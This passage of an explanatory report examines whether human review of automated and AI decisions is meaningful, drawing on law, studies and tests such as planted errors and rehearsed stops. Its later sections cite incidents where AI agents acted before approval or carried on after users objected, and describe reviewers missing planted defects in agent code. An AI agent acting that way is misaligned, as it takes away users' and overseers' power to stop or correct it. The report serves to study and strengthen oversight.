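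Detailed guidance is still developing, and the ICO published a draft on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in UK law, concludes that a review should be timely, meaningful and competent. It also notes that human review helps determine whether a decision legally counts as solely automated, and can be a legal duty in its own right. A firm may therefore need a real reviewer for appeals even if it openly automates the first decision.

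Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed and supplied with a working override. A system could meet this requirement even if the organisation using it gives staff only five seconds to review each case. Data-protection law might still apply to that organisation, but only for decisions that significantly affect individuals. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and some to 2 August 2028.

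Here is how the 50-cent signature would probably fare under each test:

| Test | What it turns on | Would the signature pass? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, read literally | Whether a person took part | Arguably |
| Official guidance on Article 22 | Authority, competence and real consideration | No |
| SCHUFA judgment | How strongly the decision follows the score | Not if the signer almost always agrees |
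| Uber judgment | What the reviews consisted of | No |
| UK Act, general rule | Meaningful involvement, including the role of profiling | Probably not, unless regulations allow it |
| UK Act, intelligence services | An opportunity to influence the decision | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the system enables a person to intervene | Possibly |

A test changes a firm's behaviour only if someone enforces it. In the earlier example, the signature leaves the buyer $1.90 better off per case, or $19,000 a year on 10,000 cases. If a regulator or court has a one-in-50 chance of examining the reviews each year, the penalty has to exceed $950,000 to outweigh that gain. The Uber drivers had to bring their case themselves, after losing their work.

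### Conditions under which control becomes nominal

The evidence for these conditions varies in strength, and several often occur together:

- A signature counts for as much as a review. Green found that laws restricting "solely" automated decisions invite this. The Uber case shows a company relying in court on reviews that turned out to be symbolic.
- Checking a case costs more than the errors it would catch. This follows from the calculation and depends on its numbers. A related pattern appeared at the software company that told engineers to double their output, where people came to review a smaller share of the code changes.
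- The buyer can't tell a good review from a bad one. Dietvorst and colleagues found that about as many people accepted a model with a trivial amount of control as with five times more. That is laboratory evidence about individuals, and companies with specialist buyers may be harder to satisfy.
- The reviewer can't examine the basis of the recommendation. Lenders that used SCHUFA's scores could reject a score but couldn't check it.
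- Someone else bears the loss. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it has little reason to pay for a second look. The evidence here is indirect, since no study measured how banks would review refusals if they bore the full cost.
- The organisation treats the machine's decision as final. Uber's drivers were told that there was no way to get their accounts back, which left nothing for a later reviewer to change.
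- Blame stops with the reviewer. Elish's cases show how this happens in public opinion. The fines on Citigroup show that regulators can prevent it by holding the firm responsible.
- Compliance means proving that a control exists. Knight's annual certificate, which stated only that "processes" existed, is the clearest case.

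## Tests of whether a person can still stop or correct the system

A person's authority limits a system if, without that person, outcomes would differ in the cases he or she would object to when well informed. Suppose software recommends 1,000 loan decisions, and an underwriter with the whole file and plenty of time would object to 40 of them. Working at his usual pace, he also overrides 40, but only ten of these are decisions he would object to after a full reading. His override rate is 4%, the same as it would be if he read every file in full, but he overrides only ten of the 40 decisions he would then object to, or 25%.

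The 25% counts decisions that a well-informed person would reject, whether or not they later prove to be errors, so it is not a catch rate. An underwriter, for example, might object to a loan that the borrower could repay only by selling her home. The criterion doesn't require objections to be right, so someone who is mostly mistaken can meet it and still make results worse. A firm should therefore measure override accuracy too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard and judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

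To measure how much a bank's loan signer influences lending, the useful comparison is with a system that approves every recommendation automatically. If the bank requires a signature on every loan, lending stops when the signer is away, so comparing lending with and without him would make him seem hugely influential even if he approved everything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) cites Baum and Laux's distinction between a person whose contribution the process needs to produce anything and a person outside the process who can prevent or change what it produces. On their account, someone who must approve every output is only a gate, and he provides no oversight if he approves routinely.

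Reviewers can't make that comparison reliably from records alone. Records show what the underwriter decided with the recommendation on his screen, but not what he would have decided without it, or if it had been wrong. Finding out requires changing what the person sees, or using an accident that already changed it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the EU AI Act, says that outsiders can observe only procedure, such as whether a firm assigned and trained an overseer, and that this is a poor proxy for effective oversight.

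### Randomise who sees the advice

Hiding the machine's advice in randomly chosen cases shows how much that advice sways people. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first court appearance, a judge either releases the arrested person on a signature bond, which needs no deposit, or requires cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula then turns its scores into a recommendation. The researchers had the recommendation for all 1,891 cases, but the judge saw it in only a random half.

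| | Advice hidden (943 cases) | Advice shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about three-quarters of cases when they saw it and in about 70% when they didn't, so the first figure alone doesn't show how often they followed its advice. Showing them the advice reduced disagreements from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%, a net drop of just under a fifth.

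Because of the selective labels problem, the researchers can't count all the judge's errors in either group, but they can still compare the groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each, *G*, would behave well on a signature bond. Without advice, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 600 behave well and 150 don't. With advice, the judge again gives them to 750 people, of whom 620 behave well and 130 don't.

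Errors without advice = 150 + (*G* − 600)

Errors with advice = 130 + (*G* − 620)

The second total is 40 lower whatever *G* is. Random assignment makes *G* the same in both groups, apart from chance differences, so it cancels out. The method also requires that the advice affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This condition would fail if judges told defendants their scores.

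In the real trial, seeing the recommendation did not change the judges' error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated a range for how the PSA would have done without a judge. It tended to do worse, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended. The judges' disagreements with it were therefore useful on average, unlike those of most bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues. The data are interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues use them to illustrate their method. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

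The main drawback is the time required. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) gives the length of the trial as two and a half years. However, a person still makes every decision, so the test is possible even where the law forbids automated decisions.

The test can understate the tool's influence, because a judge who sees the advice in half the cases may learn how the formula works and apply it in the others. A small influence also doesn't prove that the person is in control, since an underwriter who ignores the score and approves everyone would appear independent of it.

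### Compare decisions when the advice was wrong

Researchers can sometimes test whether people still correct a system by studying what they did when it was faulty. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rates each report from 1 to 20. If it estimates a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, the screen labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and workers need a supervisor's approval to drop it. The county later discovered that faulty database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers had seen some wrong scores.

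De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both versions. Among reports with the mandatory label, workers sent 66% for investigation, including 57% of those labeled by mistake. They were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the underrated ones for investigation and around 30% of the others. Investigators then found grounds to offer services in more than half of the underrated cases and 15% of the others, so the workers had noticed real differences between the cases.

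The nine-point gap for mandatory labels is smaller. Workers did not necessarily catch 43% of these errors, because a report just below the threshold may still deserve an investigation. Some workers probably dropped reports for reasons unrelated to the score, as they did with many correctly labelled ones.

This test takes little work if the organisation has stored what the screen displayed and can recalculate what it should have displayed. The organisation also has to be willing to publish its mistake, as De-Arteaga and colleagues praise the county for doing. A lender could run the same test on applicants whose credit records a bureau later corrected.

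The results may not carry over to other kinds of error. The workers could still open the county's records and see the family history that the tool had counted as zero, so the fault was easier to find than a subtle flaw in the model would be. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after its introduction would do as well, but this can't be determined from the study.

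### Plant known errors

A firm can plant errors to test its staff instead of waiting for an accident. Many airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it.

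In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport aimed to add a threat image to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners found the item in 79% of nearly 1,200 covert tests. They found a larger share of the projected items, and that share rose during the four years.

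Buser and colleagues think the gap arises because some projections are unrealistic and easy to spot. In an earlier study, screeners considered about a third of the images unrealistic. Part of the rise could come from familiarity, since the airport might replace as little as a tenth of the images each year. Screeners who did better on projections were still more likely to pass covert tests, with nearly 50% higher odds for each standard deviation in projection performance. A lender could use planted files to compare underwriters, but should expect them to miss real errors more often than planted ones.

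In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in the work of an AI coding agent. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each used the agent for six tasks. In two of the six, its code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%).

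Participants who missed a defect were usually confident in the finished code, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). This suggests that most of them hadn't noticed the problem, rather than keeping doubts to themselves. A firm therefore can't replace planted errors with a survey of reviewers' confidence. Self-rated programming skill was a better guide. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

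The catch rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a firm could raise or lower its result by choosing errors that are easier or harder to catch. To compare two teams fairly, it should plant the same errors for both. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) uses this design to compare two groups of expert reviewers of an AI-written paper, one with an AI auditing tool and one without.

Planted errors measure only how many errors people catch. A reviewer who rejects everything would score 100%, so the firm also has to count the correct cases that reviewers reject. Buser and colleagues couldn't do this because the airport's system didn't separate false alarms from bags rejected for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

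A second safeguard must also remove any planted error that the reviewer misses, so that a bank, for example, doesn't pay out a loan on a forged application it wrote for the test.

### How many planted errors are enough

If a reviewer catches all 60 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be about 5%. With a true miss rate of *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%:

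(1 − *m*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 4.9%

For larger samples, 3 ÷ *n* is a good shortcut, giving 5% for 60 errors and 1% for 300. If the reviewer misses six of the 60, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 20%.

Suppose a bank plants errors in 3% of the 400 files an underwriter reviews each month. That makes 12 test files a month, so reaching 60 takes five months. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing them takes four hours a month, plus the time needed to make them. Ten underwriters together could reach 60 in two weeks, but each would have seen only six errors. An underwriter who caught all six could still have a true miss rate of 39%.

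At the airport, about 100 projections per screener were enough to roughly separate stronger from weaker screeners, with a reliability of 0.7 (1 means no measurement error). With projections shown on 2.9% of bags, a screener reaches 100 after about 3,400 bags. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which required 159 to 324 projections depending on the period. The number rose over time because most screeners scored so high that the results no longer distinguished between them.

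These calculations account only for chance. If the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, even a thousand of them will produce a precise but misleading estimate.

### When people know that they are being tested

People look harder for errors when they expect them. When a firm announces a test week, staff expect more errors and have a personal reason to find them, since a manager will see the results. The results are therefore likely to overstate how well staff catch errors in normal work.

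In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 27.8% of the silent defects in their first three tasks and 51.4% after learning how those solutions had done. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since everyone had already done three tasks by then. Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. That is too few cases to estimate the size of the effect, but it suggests that people who are alert right after a surprise failure may not be alert the next day.

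Knowing that a test is artificial can also make people less careful, as may have happened with the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment.

Projection at airports handles the problem fairly well. Screeners know that the airport tests them all year but not which bags contain a projection, so any extra care they take becomes part of their normal work, and the test still measures it. However, screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them that it added nothing. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep doing covert tests as well.

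The test should also match the real workload. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation-security research centre, describes a study in which busy screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes, and then fell faster. A firm that plants all its errors at the start of a shift would miss this decline. For AI agents, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who receives five requests a day with one who receives 500 and may approve a malicious action after hundreds of harmless ones. Testing the second reviewer with only five requests would not show how well they catch malicious actions at their usual volume.

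### Rehearse the stop

Planted errors test whether people notice a problem and reject the decision. They don't test whether someone can stop a system that is already running. For that, a firm has to start a realistic fault without telling the people on duty when it will happen, leave them their usual screens, alerts, workload and authority, and time each step. A person can prevent the harm only if:

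Time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < time to serious harm

In the Citigroup case, the trader took about ten minutes to notice the wrong position and about three and a half more to decide and cancel. Cancelling immediately on noticing would still have been too late to prevent the fall in European share prices, but the trader's cancellation did stop most of the order from trading. Whether the control passed therefore depends on what the firm counts as serious harm, which it should decide before the rehearsal.

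An average stopping time can hide failures. Suppose a fault causes serious harm after four minutes, and staff stop it in two minutes in four rehearsals out of five but take ten minutes in the other. The average is 3.6 minutes, which is under four, but staff were too late in a fifth of the rehearsals.

When a system waits for approval before acting, the person can take as long as needed, and the weak point is whether they pay attention. This holds only if the system really waits. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks after doing something irreversible, the person is only being notified and has no control. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 incidents involving AI agents. In 60, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it before it took effect, sometimes because the agent acted too fast and sometimes because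 it never paused for approval. In another 42, an attempt to stop the agent or hand over control failed, and in 25 of these the agent carried on or went further after the user objected. These counts cover only reported failures, so they don't show how often attempts to stop an agent fail overall.

A test can also check the override mechanism without testing the person who would use it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that an approval gate blocked all high-risk requests that lacked approval, and that all such requests went ahead when the researchers removed the gate. A random number generator supplied the approvals, so the result shows that the gate works, but the researchers leave the quality of human judgement to a future study. The annual load test of trading firms' kill switches also leaves out the person who has to decide to use them.

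Rehearsals take staff time, require a safe copy of the system and sometimes interrupt real business. They mislead if they are simpler than the real event, as Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX were. Firms should also record what the system leaves behind when stopped, such as open positions or half-deleted files, since even a fast stop may leave much to repair.

### Multiplying the steps

A successful stop needs several steps to go right in turn. Suppose that in a firm's rehearsals people notice 60% of serious faults, that those who notice decide to stop the system 70% of the time, and that a stop then works in time in 90% of cases:

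0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.38

The firm stops 38% of serious faults, although the button almost always works. A perfect button would raise that only to 42%, while getting people to notice 90% of faults would raise it to 57%. Managers who spend their budget on the button because it is the easiest part to test would do better to spend it on helping people notice faults.

Each probability must be conditional on the step before it. The 70% must come from people who noticed a real or rehearsed fault, not from a survey asking whether they would press the button. If the firm measures noticing with easy planted errors and tests the button on a quiet Sunday, multiplying the results will overstate the chance that someone stops the system. A full rehearsal avoids this because it measures all the steps in the same event. Planted errors are cheaper, so a firm can use them often to track the early steps and hold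 full rehearsals a few times a year.

### Proposals for measuring oversight of AI

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes for testing compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist to check, for example, whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. At the other, researchers watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Regulators who have to check thousands of systems will be tempted to use the checklist because it is simpler.

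The checklist is cheap, but a reviewer who catches nothing can still pass it. Empirical testing requires experts in psychology or human-computer interaction, and its results may not transfer from one workplace to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with empirical tests where the checklist leaves doubt. That would save money but could miss a reviewer who approves everything, so some tests should take place even when the checklist raises no doubt.

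*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) leans towards verifying that controls exist. Its methods include confirming that an operator can take control at any time and that the system records its actions. Other proposals ask for evidence of what people do with those controls:

- *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists rejection and correction rates, the reasons for rejections, the time spent on reviews and staff training. It warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight, and wants reviews of individual cases alongside the numbers.
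- *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for explicit tests of reviewing power. It proposes looking at the quality of overrides, near misses and whether reviewers could actually have changed the outcome.
- *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds the reviewer's mental workload and how well the system recovers after an intervention.
- *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs validation, like any other part of the workflow.

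Most of these measures still come from records and share the usual weakness of records, as review time shows. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they solved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. But someone who finds a defect also needs time to fix it, so the longer time is partly a result of success. If a manager set a minimum review time, reviewers could leave the file open while they did something else. Heart-rate measurements didn't distinguish successful reviews from failed ones, and eye movements weren't a reliable guide either.

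Few results exist from applying the proposals. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, finds that organisations have widely specified oversight mechanisms, but independent evaluations have mostly used simulated conditions. The coding experiment was also simulated, with short tasks and participants who had nothing at stake. The airport data come from real work, but in that job a firm can create a realistic error by adding a picture.

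### What three organisations should record

The table applies the four tests to a bank that uses a credit score, an airline, and a company whose staff supervise AI coding agents:

| Test | Lender | Airline | AI-agent deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise the advice | Underwriter's decision on files with the score shown or hidden | In a simulator, crew's choice of action with the automation's guidance shown or hidden | Reviewer's decision on code changes with the automated reviewer's verdict shown or hidden |
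| Wrong advice | Score displayed, corrected score, and the decision | Faulty reading or mode, what the crew saw, and what they did | Harmful action, what the prompt displayed, and whether the user approved it |
| Planted errors | Forged or mixed-up files caught, and sound files rejected | In a simulator, instrument faults noticed and correctly diagnosed | Dangerous commands and hidden defects caught, and the number of prompts seen beforehand |
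| Rehearsed stop | Time from a scoring fault to a halt in automatic approvals, and loans paid out meanwhile | Time from a fault to the right control action, and to stable flight | Time from an unauthorised action to the end of all the agent's access, and actions completed meanwhile |
| Time to serious harm | Usually until the bank pays out the money | Seconds to minutes | Seconds for a deletion, longer for a faulty code change |

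The lender can run these tests most easily, because it handles many similar cases and can hide the software's score from reviewers without endangering anyone. It is most likely to fail by detecting errors too slowly. If the software wrongly approves applicants and the bank pays out the next morning, managers who rely on a weekly report can't stop those loans, even if they have the authority to.

An airline can't plant faults on passenger flights, so it tests pilots in simulators, where they expect something to go wrong. It should therefore vary the faults, include some sessions without any, and assume that pilots would react more slowly on a real flight. It can compare the simulator reaction times with recorded data from real flights on which an instrument failed.

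A company that uses AI agents can plant commands that do nothing if the user approves them, as Anthropic did. It should run the stop rehearsal in a copy of its systems and check that no background process keeps working after the user presses "stop". If staff run several agents at once, the rehearsal has to include several, because the one that goes wrong may be one nobody is watching. The company should repeat the tests when the agent's model changes, since the new model may make different errors from the ones staff have learned to look for.
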